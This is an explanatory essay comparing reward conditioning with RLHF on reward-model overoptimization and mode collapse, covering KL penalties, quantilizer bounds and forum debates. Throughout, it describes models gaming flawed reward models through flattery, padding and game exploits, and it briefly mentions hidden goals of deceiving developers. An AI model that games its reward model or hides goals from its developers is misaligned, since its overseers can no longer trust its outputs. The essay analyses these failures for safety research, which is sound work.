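# Does reward conditioning avoid reward-model overoptimization and mode collapse?

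## What reward conditioning, RLHF, overoptimization and mode collapse are

Reward conditioning, also known as conditional training, is a method for getting a language model to write text that people would rate highly. Developers score each piece of text in a large dataset, put a label with the score in front of it, and train the model to predict the labelled text. When using the model, they put a high-score label at the start of the prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the better-known method for the same goal. In RLHF, the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

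Reward conditioning and RLHF both rely on an imperfect reward model. Under RLHF, the reward model's scores can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, which is called overoptimization. The answers can also shrink to a narrow range, which is called mode collapse. Advocates of reward conditioning claim that it is less prone to both problems. This is hard to check because versions of each method differ considerably, and because the comparison requires a way to measure both problems.

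### Language models and reward models

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these probabilities (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*). To write an answer, the model draws one token at a time from this distribution, so the same prompt can yield many different answers. The base distribution is the distribution of outputs before any selection for reward.

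A language model trained on internet text imitates bad text as well as good. Developers who want only good outputs need a way to score them, and people cannot grade millions of outputs, so developers train a reward model, or proxy reward, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They usually show people two responses, record which one they prefer, and fit the reward model so that the difference between its two scores predicts the choice. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A difference of one point then means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a difference of two points means an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to every score does not change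 it.

Some reward functions are simpler, such as a classifier that detects insults or a program that counts style errors in code. All of them are imperfect proxies for what people want.

### RLHF with PPO

The algorithm that made RLHF popular for language models is proximal policy optimization (PPO). One round of training runs as follows.

1. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
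2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. PPO compares each score with an estimate of the score to expect, and adjusts the model's weights so that responses that beat the estimate become likelier and the others less likely. A cap limits how far a single update can move the model.
4. The next round starts from the altered model, which writes fresh responses.

Most set-ups also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual form of this penalty, in which training replaces the raw score r(x) with r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)). Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is a constant that the developer picks. The fraction π(x)/π₀(x) is called the density ratio, and it measures how many times more likely an output is under π than under π₀. If training has made a response twenty times more likely, the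 penalty takes 3.0β off its score.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over the model's own outputs. It measures, in nats, how far one distribution has moved from another. Suppose a model is asked for a number from one to ten. Before training, it gives each number equally often. After training, it answers "seven" 91% of the time and each of the other numbers 1% of the time. The density ratio for "seven" is 9.1, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 1.8 nats.

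The whole objective of KL-penalised RLHF is then

E[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

and β sets the rate of exchange. At β = 0.1, another nat of divergence pays only if it brings at least a tenth of a point of reward. With no penalty at all, the best possible model by this measure puts its entire probability on the one sequence with the highest score, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. With a penalty, the optimum is a reweighted copy of the base distribution, known as the exponential tilt.

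PPO baselines can differ in the strength of their KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the penalty to zero in all its PPO runs except those that studied the penalty. A result against PPO without a penalty may not hold against PPO with a strong one.

### Reward conditioning

Reward conditioning uses the same kind of scorer in a different place. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) built the simplest version into the first stage of a model's training.

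1. They split each training document into sentences, or into lines where the document was code, and scored every one.
2. They sorted the scores into two bins, on either side of a threshold.
3. In front of each sentence they placed a control token, a special token that states the reward level: "good" for the upper bin, "bad" for the lower. They left a random 1% of sentences without a label, which slightly improved the model's general ability.
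4. They trained the model on the result by ordinary next-token prediction.
5. To generate text, they started the model off with the "good" token.

Because every training sentence begins with its label, a model trained this way tends to generate labels too, including "bad" ones. For two of their three tasks, the experimenters therefore set the probability of both labels to zero during generation.

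The training loss in reward conditioning measures only how well the model predicts labelled text, and it counts low-reward text as much as high-reward text. After training, the user chooses what level of reward to aim for by picking a label. PPO instead trains the model's weights to produce text that scores highly.

Quark is a more elaborate version that works in a loop. The model writes continuations of a set of prompts, and a scorer grades them. Lu and colleagues then sort the whole pool by score into K equal-sized bins (five in their work on toxicity and sentiment), give each bin its own reward token, and train the model to predict each text from its token. The model then writes new text from prompts that include the top token, and this text joins the pool for another round of sorting. The training loss also includes a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, so both reward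 conditioning and the penalty may contribute to any good results from Quark.

Reward conditioning reached language models by two routes. The first began in reinforcement learning, where *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving an agent the desired reward as an input instead of having it predict rewards, as older methods did. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this proposal into a practical algorithm. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), written at the same time, explained that such an agent can learn from poor data because a mediocre run is still a perfect example of how to get a mediocre score. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then applied the method to the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The second route began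 in text generation with *CTRL* (2019), a language model trained on text prefixed with control codes that named a property of the text. Quark combined the two approaches in 2022 and took its KL penalty from work with PPO. Conditional pretraining followed in 2023. Roboticists still use the original form, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes conditioning on a target reward as widely used.

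### What a high label asks for

Reward-conditioning methods all condition on high reward, but how they do so affects how much optimization pressure they put on the reward model.

Asking a model for a score above a threshold is only as demanding as the threshold. To keep personal information out of text, Korbak and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at zero detected items, so "good" covered every sentence in which the detector found no personal information. If nine-tenths of a dataset qualifies as good, the "good" token applies very mild pressure, because a model that has learned the labels perfectly will make each qualifying text only about 1.1 times as likely as it is without the token.

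When a model is asked for the top of K equal bins, a perfect learner makes every text in that bin K times as likely and excludes the rest. With five bins, each text in the top bin becomes five times as likely. This version of reward conditioning is the closest to a quantilizer, which samples at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution instead of taking the best option. However, Lu and colleagues sort the whole pool together rather than prompt by prompt, so the top token may exclude almost nothing on a prompt that nearly always draws civil replies and almost everything on a hostile one.

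The decision transformer and the method of Kumar and colleagues condition on an exact number, which may be one that no training example reached. Schmidhuber, for instance, offers as one option a command for twice the highest total reward that the agent has ever achieved. The model then has to extrapolate, and no training data determine what it will do. If the request is instead for anything above a threshold or in the top bin, some training examples always meet it. Schmidhuber also described a switch that turns "get this much" into "get more than this much". Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such relative commands in two small test problems.

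### The two failures and how to measure them

Overoptimization means that the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. The gold reward is a more trusted score that the optimizer doesn't use, so it shows whether a gain in proxy reward is real. For example, suppose the proxy is a reward model for summaries that has learned people's tendency to prefer the longer of two. Training against it first produces fuller summaries, which people do like better, and later produces padded ones. The proxy reward rises throughout, but the gold reward falls once the padding starts.

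Human judges would be the natural source of gold scores, but the effects are small and measuring them takes many labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of responses, and used these as proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The design makes overoptimization inexpensive to measure, but it assumes that the gold model's scores are correct. If that model overrates confident nonsense, an increase in confident nonsense counts as real improvement.

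Mode collapse means that a model keeps giving the same or similar answers when many different ones would be acceptable. The model that says "seven" 91% of the time is an example. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so mode collapse lowers it. Ten equally likely answers have an entropy of 2.3 nats, while the distribution that favours "seven" has an entropy of 0.5 nats.

Mode collapse and reward-model overoptimization often occur together, but they are separate problems. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that, without a penalty, even a reward function that captured human preferences perfectly would make the optimal policy produce only a single best sequence. A model could also exploit a flawed reward model while producing varied text. Evidence that reward conditioning preserves variety is therefore not evidence that it exploits the reward model less.

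Calibration is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a calibrated model assigns 80% probability to each of a set of answers, about four-fifths of them are right. Calibration is relevant to mode collapse because a model that has concentrated its probability on one answer can no longer express uncertainty through its probabilities. This matters even in translation or summarisation, where a user may want only one output, because the spread of probability over the alternatives measures how uncertain the model is.

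### Filtered fine-tuning and best-of-n

Evidence about two neighbouring methods often stands in for evidence about reward conditioning, and it fits only in part.

Filtered fine-tuning trains only on the high-scoring samples, without labels. If the filter and the "good" token use the same threshold, a perfect learner would learn the same distribution from filtering as from conditioning on "good". Real learners differ because the conditioned model can also learn from the rejected text, while the filtered model has less data and must repeat it more often. In the 2023 experiments, the thresholds also applied to different units of text, since the filter dropped whole documents by their average score while the control tokens marked single sentences.

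Best-of-n draws n outputs from the language model, without training it, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the base distribution has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.8 nats for n = 5 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. Best-of-5 differs from conditioning on the top fifth of scores, because the best of five draws falls outside the top fifth about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The more important difference is that best-of-n picks the highest-scoring draw, whereas conditioning on a bin does not favor higher scores within the bin. If the scorer's worst mistakes are at the very top of its range, best-of-n with a large n will look worse than conditioning on a broad bin.

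### At the same gain in what?

Any method will avoid overoptimization and mode collapse if it hardly changes the model. The claim that reward conditioning exploits the reward model less than PPO and keeps more variety therefore means little unless the two methods are compared at the same stated gain.

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence, which measures how far a method has moved the model, to compare methods. In their experiments, PPO increased KL far more than best-of-n did for a similar amount of optimization. A model can also change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL without changing the proxy or true score. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score.

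A fair test of exploitation compares the methods' gold reward at equal proxy reward. It should also report the highest gold reward each method reaches at any setting, because a method that never reaches high proxy scores is never tested where the scorer is weakest. A fair test of variety compares how much entropy each method loses for the same gain in gold reward, since any real improvement narrows the outputs somewhat by removing bad answers. Both tests depend on the settings, such as whether conditioning uses a "good" token that covers most of the data or the top token of five, and whether PPO uses a strong KL penalty or none.

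## The case that conditioning exploits raters less and keeps variety

A developer can get high-scoring outputs by searching for whatever scores highest or by imitating existing outputs that scored well. Advocates of reward conditioning, who made their case mostly on AI safety forums in 2022 and 2023, expect a search to find the reward model's mistakes and imitation to stay close to what people ordinarily write.

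### Imitating good examples instead of searching for a maximum

Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, uses pictures of cats to illustrate the difference between maximizing a score and conditioning. Adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" score produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that looks nothing like a cat. When a generative model trained on captioned images is asked for a cat, it samples from the kind of images that carry the caption "cat", so the result looks normal.

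Marks expects the same of agents. An agent that optimizes the world for a score may produce a very strange outcome that scores well. A decision transformer trained on people playing the video game Breakout, then conditioned on a high score, will try to play like a person who gets a high score. Human examples also reflect preferences that the score leaves out. If nobody in the training data ever knocks over a vase, a model that imitates them is unlikely to knock one over, even if the score doesn't penalize breakage.

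Marks describes these points as somewhere between "suggestive argument sketches" and attempts to justify an intuition. He notes that harmful behaviour may differ only slightly from good behaviour, so a small imitation error could produce it. A commenter added that people avoid going near the vase, so the data contain no examples of what to do there, and a model that strays too close may behave wildly. Marks agreed that unfamiliar situations remain a problem. He was weakly reassured that the image generator DALL-E 2 still drew normal-looking pictures when prompted with gibberish.

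A toy example from the forum debate about RLHF suggests why selecting outputs might protect quality better than retraining a model. In the example, proxy score and true quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. If a developer selects outputs that score two standard deviations above average, their average quality will be one standard deviation above the mean. Changing the model's weights could raise scores by the same amount through a change that affects only the score, leaving quality no better. The example shows that this is possible, but its author was unsure what changes RLHF makes in practice. Another participant guessed that RLHF would strengthen whatever produces quality along with whatever produces high scores, which would leave no clear difference between the methods.

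### Asking for a high but ordinary score

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argued in December 2022 that conditioning was better than RLHF for the language models of the time. He reasoned that RLHF pushes towards the highest score available, even if that means exploiting the biases of human raters, while conditioning lets a developer ask for a high score that people still regularly reach.

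Suppose raters have graded 1,000 replies out of ten. Fifty got a nine, of which 48 are good and two merely flatter the reader. One got a ten by flattering the reader perfectly. A search for the highest-rated reply returns that one. A model that has learned the ratings perfectly and is asked for a nine gives a good reply 96% of the time. Quantilizers rest on the same reasoning, and a mathematical bound on the harm they can do supports it.

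Steiner conceded that conditioning still exploits raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. In the example, a request for a ten returns only flattery. He thought the problem was the highest-scoring behaviour itself, whichever method finds it. Developers may still want extreme scores. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, which announces software for training on numerical rewards, lists as a possible benefit that users could request a reward of 2 when the highest reward in training was 1. Steiner's argument does not support such a request, because no human example earned that score.

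He also conceded that conditioning makes the model's prediction problem much harder than RLHF does, so performance tends to be worse. Decision transformers had still produced somewhat competitive results. Marks expected a model that imitates people to do little better than the best of them. Korbak and colleagues expected conditional pretraining to need more data than RLHF for deployable assistants like ChatGPT, and suggested using it to reduce the amount of RLHF rather than replace it.

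Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that agents conditioned on a desired reward can fail badly when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can take a safe five points or make a bet that pays ten points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every past run that earned ten points made the bet, so an agent asked for ten points will always bet and average one point. Luck matters less for text if a reward model always gives the same text the same score. It matters more if the labels come directly from people, because a top rating may reflect a generous rater as well as a good answer.

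Steiner's judgement of performance is from 2022, and researchers are still revising the decision transformer. For instance, *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that the standard design needlessly feeds the model its whole history of reward targets.

### Why conditioning might keep more variety

Steiner argues that RLHF with a weak KL penalty removes variation that affects the score, while conditioning trains the model to reproduce the full range of text that earned a given rating. The example of the model picking a number from one to ten illustrates how the two objectives differ.

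Suppose the training data contain each number equally often, always with the label "good". The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the number that came next. A model that gives every number a 10% chance has an average loss of 2.3 nats, while one that answers "seven" 91% of the time has an average loss of 4.2 nats. Training therefore pushes the model towards an even spread.

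Suppose a reward model scores "seven" a hundredth of a point above the other numbers. Under RLHF without a KL penalty, the best possible model always answers "seven". With a penalty of β = 0.1, it answers "seven" only 10.9% of the time. The large difference between RLHF and conditioning therefore almost disappears when the penalty is strong, which is why Steiner limited his claim to small penalties.

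*Mysteries of mode collapse* gives a similar reason for expecting RLHF to reduce variety. Predictive training rewards calibration, so the model's entropy should be as high as the data allow, whereas it makes sense for reinforcement learning to destroy entropy.

Steiner thought variety would help people who want something specific that is hard to describe, because they could choose from several attempts. He thought it would also help a product that suggests ways to continue a sentence, but would be much less important for an AI that acts in the real world.

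Conditioning lowers entropy on average across the labels, so it does not preserve all of the base distribution's variety. Korbak and colleagues write that conditioning on a preference, such as inoffensiveness, necessarily lowers entropy but still leaves a diverse range of inoffensive text. However, conditioning on a high label can raise entropy when the base model mostly gives one bad answer. Suppose a base model gives one rude reply 90% of the time and ten polite replies 1% of the time each. Its entropy is 0.56 nats. A perfect learner asked for politeness gives the ten polite replies equally often, which raises the entropy to 2.3 nats.

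### Claims about training and claims about the trained model

In a post of February 2023 about their pretraining experiments, Korbak and colleagues combined the arguments about exploitation and variety with several others:

- Conditional training does not optimize the model to maximize reward. It produces a model that can generalize to high reward, and such a model is likely to exploit the reward model less.
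- The trained model does not typically suffer from mode collapse, because it imitates a diverse subset of web text.
- Conditioning on a desired outcome is closely related to quantilization, which gives no incentive to keep optimizing once an output is good enough.
- People can still understand the model as a predictor of web text, which makes its behaviour easier to reason about. RLHF can also count as a form of conditioning, but it is far less clear what the model is conditioned on.
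- Human writing is inconsistent, but it typically gives catastrophic outcomes a very low probability. The model should therefore behave predictably as long as its prompts resemble its training data.
- Training is purely offline, which means that the model never learns from text that it wrote itself and cannot influence its own training data.
- The training loss concerns only prediction, so it is simple and myopic. This might make the model less likely to develop long-term goals, including a hidden goal of deceiving its developers.

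Korbak and colleagues ask readers to treat these broader conclusions as hypotheses, for which their experiments usually give some evidence but not conclusive evidence.

The claims about the loss and offline data describe the training procedure, so anyone can confirm them by reading the algorithm. However, not every version of reward conditioning is offline, since Quark trains repeatedly on its own outputs.

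A training procedure that never maximizes reward can still produce a model that exploits the reward model, so claims about the trained model's behavior need separate evidence. Flattery and padding are common in human writing. If the reward model overrates them, many flattering and padded texts in the training data will be labelled "good", and a model that predicts this data well will flatter and pad more when asked for "good" text.

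Researchers can test the claims about exploitation and variety by measuring gold reward and entropy. Marks proposed repeating OpenAI's work on summaries with a conditioned model that learns from its own outputs. In OpenAI's work, training against a fixed reward model eventually produced summaries that people disliked, and the new experiment would show how quickly the same failure appears. He also suggested checking whether such a model discovers a known trick for unlimited points in the video game Qbert. Researchers could test whether human text keeps a model predictable by giving it prompts that are less and less like its training data.

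The claims about catastrophic outcomes and long-term goals are much harder to test, since they concern more capable systems than the 124-million-parameter models in the 2023 experiments. Those experiments also don't show how conditional pretraining compares with RLHF. Korbak and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning instead, and they measured success mainly with the same reward functions they had used to label the training data.

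### The objection that both methods output a distribution

A commenter on Steiner's post argued that he had read too much into the difference between the training objectives. Conditioning and RLHF both produce a network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, and users can choose how to sample from either network. For example, top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p. The commenter considered this similar in spirit to quantilization.

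The commenter also rejected the claim that RLHF tries to get the highest possible score, arguing that a model trained with RLHF need not seek reward at all and that the training algorithm may never reach the maximum. Developers do not seek the maximum either, since they check for bad outputs that the reward model scores highly. The commenter also pointed to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that showed mode collapse even though it was trained to imitate highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports collapse in this model on prompts where its RLHF-trained successor showed none.

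Steiner accepted that his remark about the highest score was sloppy, but he defended the distinction between the two kinds of output using proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probabilities. The loss in next-token training is one such rule, so it makes sense to read the model's outputs as probabilities. Steiner described KL-penalised RLHF as giving the model a budget for changing the base model's probabilities to increase reward, so that its outputs combine a forecast of what people would write with a preference for what scores well. The commenter replied that the outputs are real probabilities in both cases, because a model trained by reinforcement learning also gives a distribution over its next action.

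Steiner's reply supports a prediction about calibration more than one about variety. A well-trained predictor's probability for a continuation estimates how often it occurs in text with a given label, while an RLHF model's probability partly reflects how well the continuation scores. But a proper scoring rule favours the true probabilities only on average over the whole distribution of text, so a model that makes many passes over a small set of highly rated samples can become overconfident about them and lose variety without any reinforcement learning. Steiner acknowledged that he had never seen anyone check for mode collapse in language models fine-tuned as decision transformers on narrow tasks such as chess.

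## How conditioning on a high score resembles quantilization

Korbak and colleagues claim that reward conditioning is closely related to quantilization, and this is the part of their case that comes with a proof. A model that has perfectly learned to write text scoring above a threshold is a quantilizer, and a quantilizer can do only a limited multiple of the harm its base distribution does. However, a trained language model may not meet the proof's conditions.

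### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper as an alternative to agents that maximize a utility function. MIRI explains in *New paper* (2015) that the base distribution might consist of the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. MIRI's example is a system for reducing cancer. Spreading another fatal illness would lower the cancer rate, but people almost never do such things, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do them either. Quantilization is a form of mild, or soft, optimization, which covers any method that deliberately limits how hard a system pursues its goal.

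A q-quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring outputs that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and samples from them in their original proportions. If output x has probability γ(x) under the base distribution, its new probability Q(x) is γ(x)/q if it is kept and zero otherwise. When the cut-off falls in the middle of an output's probability, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives that output whatever probability is left over. So Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every output, which means that none becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was.

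The bound on harm follows directly. Let c(x) be the harm that output x does, which can be zero but never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (γ(x)/q)·c(x) = (1/q)·E_γ[c].

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of its base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

A quantilizer's bound on expected harm holds for any harm function, so a developer doesn't need to know where the reward model errs. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base model's replies is a disaster. In the worst case, the reward model ranks every disaster in the top tenth, and one in 100 of the 0.1-quantilizer's replies is a disaster. If the reward model ranks every disaster below the top tenth, the quantilizer never produces one. A system that always gives the highest-scoring reply has no such protection, because that reply may be a disaster.

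The harm can also be defined as the reward model's error. Let c(x) be the number of points by which the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward, or zero where it doesn't, and let k be the average of c over the base distribution. The expected proxy reward of the quantilizer's outputs then exceeds their expected gold reward by at most k/q, which limits overoptimization.

Taylor also proved, as Carey explains, that no other rule gets a higher expected score with the same safety guarantee. If a rule makes some output more than 1/q times as likely, the bound fails when all the harm comes from that output. Among rules that stay within this cap, the quantilizer scores highest because it gives the top outputs as much probability as the cap allows. Best-of-ten, for example, never makes an output more than ten times as likely, so it has the same bound as a 0.1-quantilizer. But if scores follow a bell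 curve, best-of-ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while the quantilizer averages 1.75.

According to a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, the theorem applies to a developer who can easily specify a safe policy but knows nothing about the possible harm except that it is never negative. A developer who knows more about where the reward model fails may be able to do better.

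### Conditioning on a threshold

Suppose a fraction q of outputs drawn from the base distribution γ score at least t. By Bayes' rule, p(x | score ≥ t) equals γ(x)/q for every output that scores at least t and zero for all others. This is exactly the q-quantilizer, but a threshold cannot split outputs with the same score, so some values of q are unavailable.

Every output that the conditioned distribution can produce has a density ratio of 1/q, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q). At q = 0.1, the density ratio is at most 10 and the KL divergence is 2.30 nats.

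The cap on the density ratio is a stronger guarantee than a limit on KL. Suppose a model gives 10% of its probability to a text that the base distribution produces one time in a billion, and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts the same. The density ratio for that text is 100 million, but the KL divergence is only 1.7 nats. Under the exponential tilt, the density ratio keeps growing with the score.

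In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) called sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model a natural way to build a quantilizer. The most literal method is to draw outputs from the base model until one passes the threshold, which requires no further training. This takes 1/q draws on average, or ten at q = 0.1, and Jermyn considered quantilizing resource-intensive for the advantage it brings. Reward conditioning moves most of the computation into training, after which a single draw is enough, but the result is only an approximate quantilizer.

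For requests for an exact score, the cap depends instead on how common that score is. If a fraction p of the base distribution has exactly the requested score, a perfect learner makes each of those outputs 1/p times as likely, and p can be tiny. In the earlier example of 1,000 graded replies, fifty scored nine and one scored ten. A request for a nine makes each qualifying reply 20 times as likely, while a request for a ten makes the single flattering reply 1,000 times as likely. With finely graded scores, almost every exact score is rare, and if nothing in the base distribution has the requested score, there is no cap.

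Marks suggested in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* that an agent could condition on a chosen percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th. A commenter called this quantilizing, but the two can differ. If 1% of the data has exactly the reward at the 95th percentile, conditioning on that reward makes those samples 100 times as likely as they are in the data, whereas quantilizing to the top 5% makes the selected samples 20 times as likely. However, conditioning on the exact reward excludes the highest scores, where a reward model's errors may be worst.

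### An acceptable base and an accurate fit

How much the bound protects against depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, and asks where such trusted distributions come from. For a language model the usual answer is human text, in which catastrophic advice is rare but flattery isn't. If 5% of ordinary replies flatter the reader, a 0.05-quantilizer could do so every time without violating the bound. The bound therefore helps most with rare harms and hardly at all with common faults, which include many of the biases that reward models learn from human raters.

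Jermyn doubted that quantilizing improves much on the underlying generative model, since a quantilizer is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replied that Taylor wanted something safer than a maximizer, and that nobody expected filtering to make a generative model safer than it already was. That reply seems right, but it supports the comparison with RLHF more than any claim that a conditioned model is itself safe.

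The fraction q also has to be calculated separately for each prompt. If a label applies to 10% of the whole dataset but only 1% of the base model's replies to a hostile prompt, the cap for that prompt is 100, not 10.

A trained model only approximates the conditional distribution. Suppose an exact quantilizer would produce a disaster in at most 1% of its replies. If the trained model misplaces 2% of its probability, all of it on disasters, its disaster rate can reach 3%. This error could add as little as 0.02 nats to the training loss for a whole reply, so a developer watching the loss could easily miss it. Carey raises the same concern about quantilizers that learn from a limited number of demonstrations. If a rule gives any probability to an output outside the base distribution, its harm has no theoretical bound, because nothing is known about how bad that output is.

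### When every sentence has its own label

The bound assumes a single selection over complete outputs, but Korbak and colleagues labeled every sentence. In a discussion of the experiments, Korbak said that "good" had tended to mark only about the safest 5% of sentences. (This was in answer to a question about toxic text, and the threshold for personal information was probably looser.) At 5%, the bound for one sentence is 20. If a model writes ten sentences, each conditioned on "good", and 5% of the possible continuations qualify each time, the bound for the whole reply is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, and the KL divergence rises from 3.0 nats to 30.

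The combined factor should be smaller for real text, because good sentences tend to follow good sentences. If 5% of opening sentences qualify and half of the continuations qualify at each later step, the first sentence contributes a factor of 20 and each of the other nine contributes a factor of two. The product is about 10,000, still far above 20.

Whether the larger cap matters depends on the kind of harm. An insult causes harm within one sentence, so the expected harm from insults in each sentence is at most 20 times what it would be if the base model wrote the sentence at that point in the text. In a letter that persuades someone to hand over their savings, each sentence may be polite and unremarkable. The harm comes from the sentences in combination, so only a cap on the whole letter limits it.

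Scoring complete replies and labelling each one once avoids the problem, because the cap is then 1/q for the whole reply, however long it is. Quark labels its texts this way, but it also retrains on its own outputs, which is another way the selection can compound.

### Ordinary steps in an extraordinary plan

The same objection applies to agents that take many actions. Suppose a quantilizer trades shares, and each morning it picks from the top tenth of what a human trader might do that day. Each day's trades are fairly ordinary, but no human trader makes top-tenth trades 250 days in a row. Over the year, the quantilizer can be up to 10²⁵⁰ times as likely as the human to make a given series of trades, and a cap that high rules out nothing. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

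One reply is to rank whole policies (complete rules for what to do in every situation) and select among them once. Carey sets up multi-step tasks this way. Benjamin Kolb considers this infeasible in *Scalable Soft Optimization* because it gives no workable way to break the selection down into individual actions.

Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests drawing actions one at a time, each conditioned on the ones before it. The agent draws the first action in proportion to how often that action begins a plan in the top fraction of all plans. It then draws the second in proportion to how often that action follows the first in such plans, and so on. The finished plan is equivalent to a single draw from the quantilizer over whole plans, so the selection pressure does not compound with each action. A commenter objected that exact factorizations of this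 kind are probably rare, so approximating them would bring the problem back.

The objection has less force for text because language models factorize the probability of a reply exactly into next-token probabilities. A model that has perfectly learned to predict text from one label per reply therefore samples from the whole-reply quantilizer one token at a time. Errors in learning can still build up over a long reply. Conversations and computer tasks are harder cases because a user or a program supplies some of the steps. Conditioning on a good outcome can then lead a model to act as though it could choose those steps too, like the agents that take bad bets in Paster and colleagues' work.

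Researchers have also studied quantilization directly for sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a quantilizing agent in ergodic problems, roughly those in which no mistake is permanent. Vanessa Kosoy addresses finite multi-step problems in two 2018 posts listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page.

### Choosing q

A smaller q raises the proxy reward and weakens the guarantee. A developer who knows k, the reward model's average overrating on base outputs, can weigh these two effects against each other. The table assumes that proxy scores follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, and that k is 0.1 points.

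| q | Average proxy reward | Most the proxy can overrate (k/q) | Guaranteed gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10.0 | −7.33 |

The best guarantee comes at about q = 0.2. The guarantees assume the worst case, in which all the reward model's errors are at the top of its ranking, so the gold reward may keep rising well past that point. But a developer who sees only the proxy column has no reason to stop there. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* leaves open how an agent might set its own threshold.

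Gillen derives the strength of optimization from a generalisation bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new data of the same kind as its training data. Gillen's agent has a probability distribution over each plan's true value, rather than a single score. The bound limits the average error of these distributions in predicting the true values of ordinary plans. Selecting plans with a density ratio of at most 1/q raises this limit by a factor of at most 1/q, by the same argument as for harm. The agent then considers every utility function that the raised limit allows, and picks the distribution over plans that does best in the worst case.

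If we know only a limit on the average distance between the proxy and true values, the optimal distribution is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's more detailed information, the optimal distribution is often still a quantilizer, but in some of his toy examples it excludes the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too unreliable. This gives some support to requesting a high score below the maximum.

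Gillen notes that such bounds are fairly easy to get from a held-out sample of data, though they tend to be loose. For example, one theoretical bound on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier is about 16%, while the real error is about 1.8%. His toy examples use invented bounds, and he concedes that the method limits an agent's abilities and that developers would be tempted to bypass those limits. His setup also assumes that true values lie between zero and one. Without a limit like this, a sample of 10,000 texts could easily miss a one-in-a-million error large enough to dominate the average.

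One can also dispute the need for a q. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023) argue in *AISC team report* that an agent with correct beliefs about the proxy's errors should simply maximize, since its estimates already allow for them. They turn to soft optimization because real beliefs are approximate, and maximizing against approximate beliefs brings back the original problem. A commenter on Gillen's post added that almost any way of restraining an optimizer, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. Choosing between quantilization and a KL penalty therefore requires an argument about which worst-case problem more closely resembles the real one.

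### When quantilization pays

In Carey's analysis, the method with the best guarantee depends on the kind of error. Carey models true performance as the explicit reward plus a hidden part, and the demonstrations guarantee only that the hidden part averages at least −k. If the hidden part has an upper limit, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either plain imitation or plain maximization gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If it has neither, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

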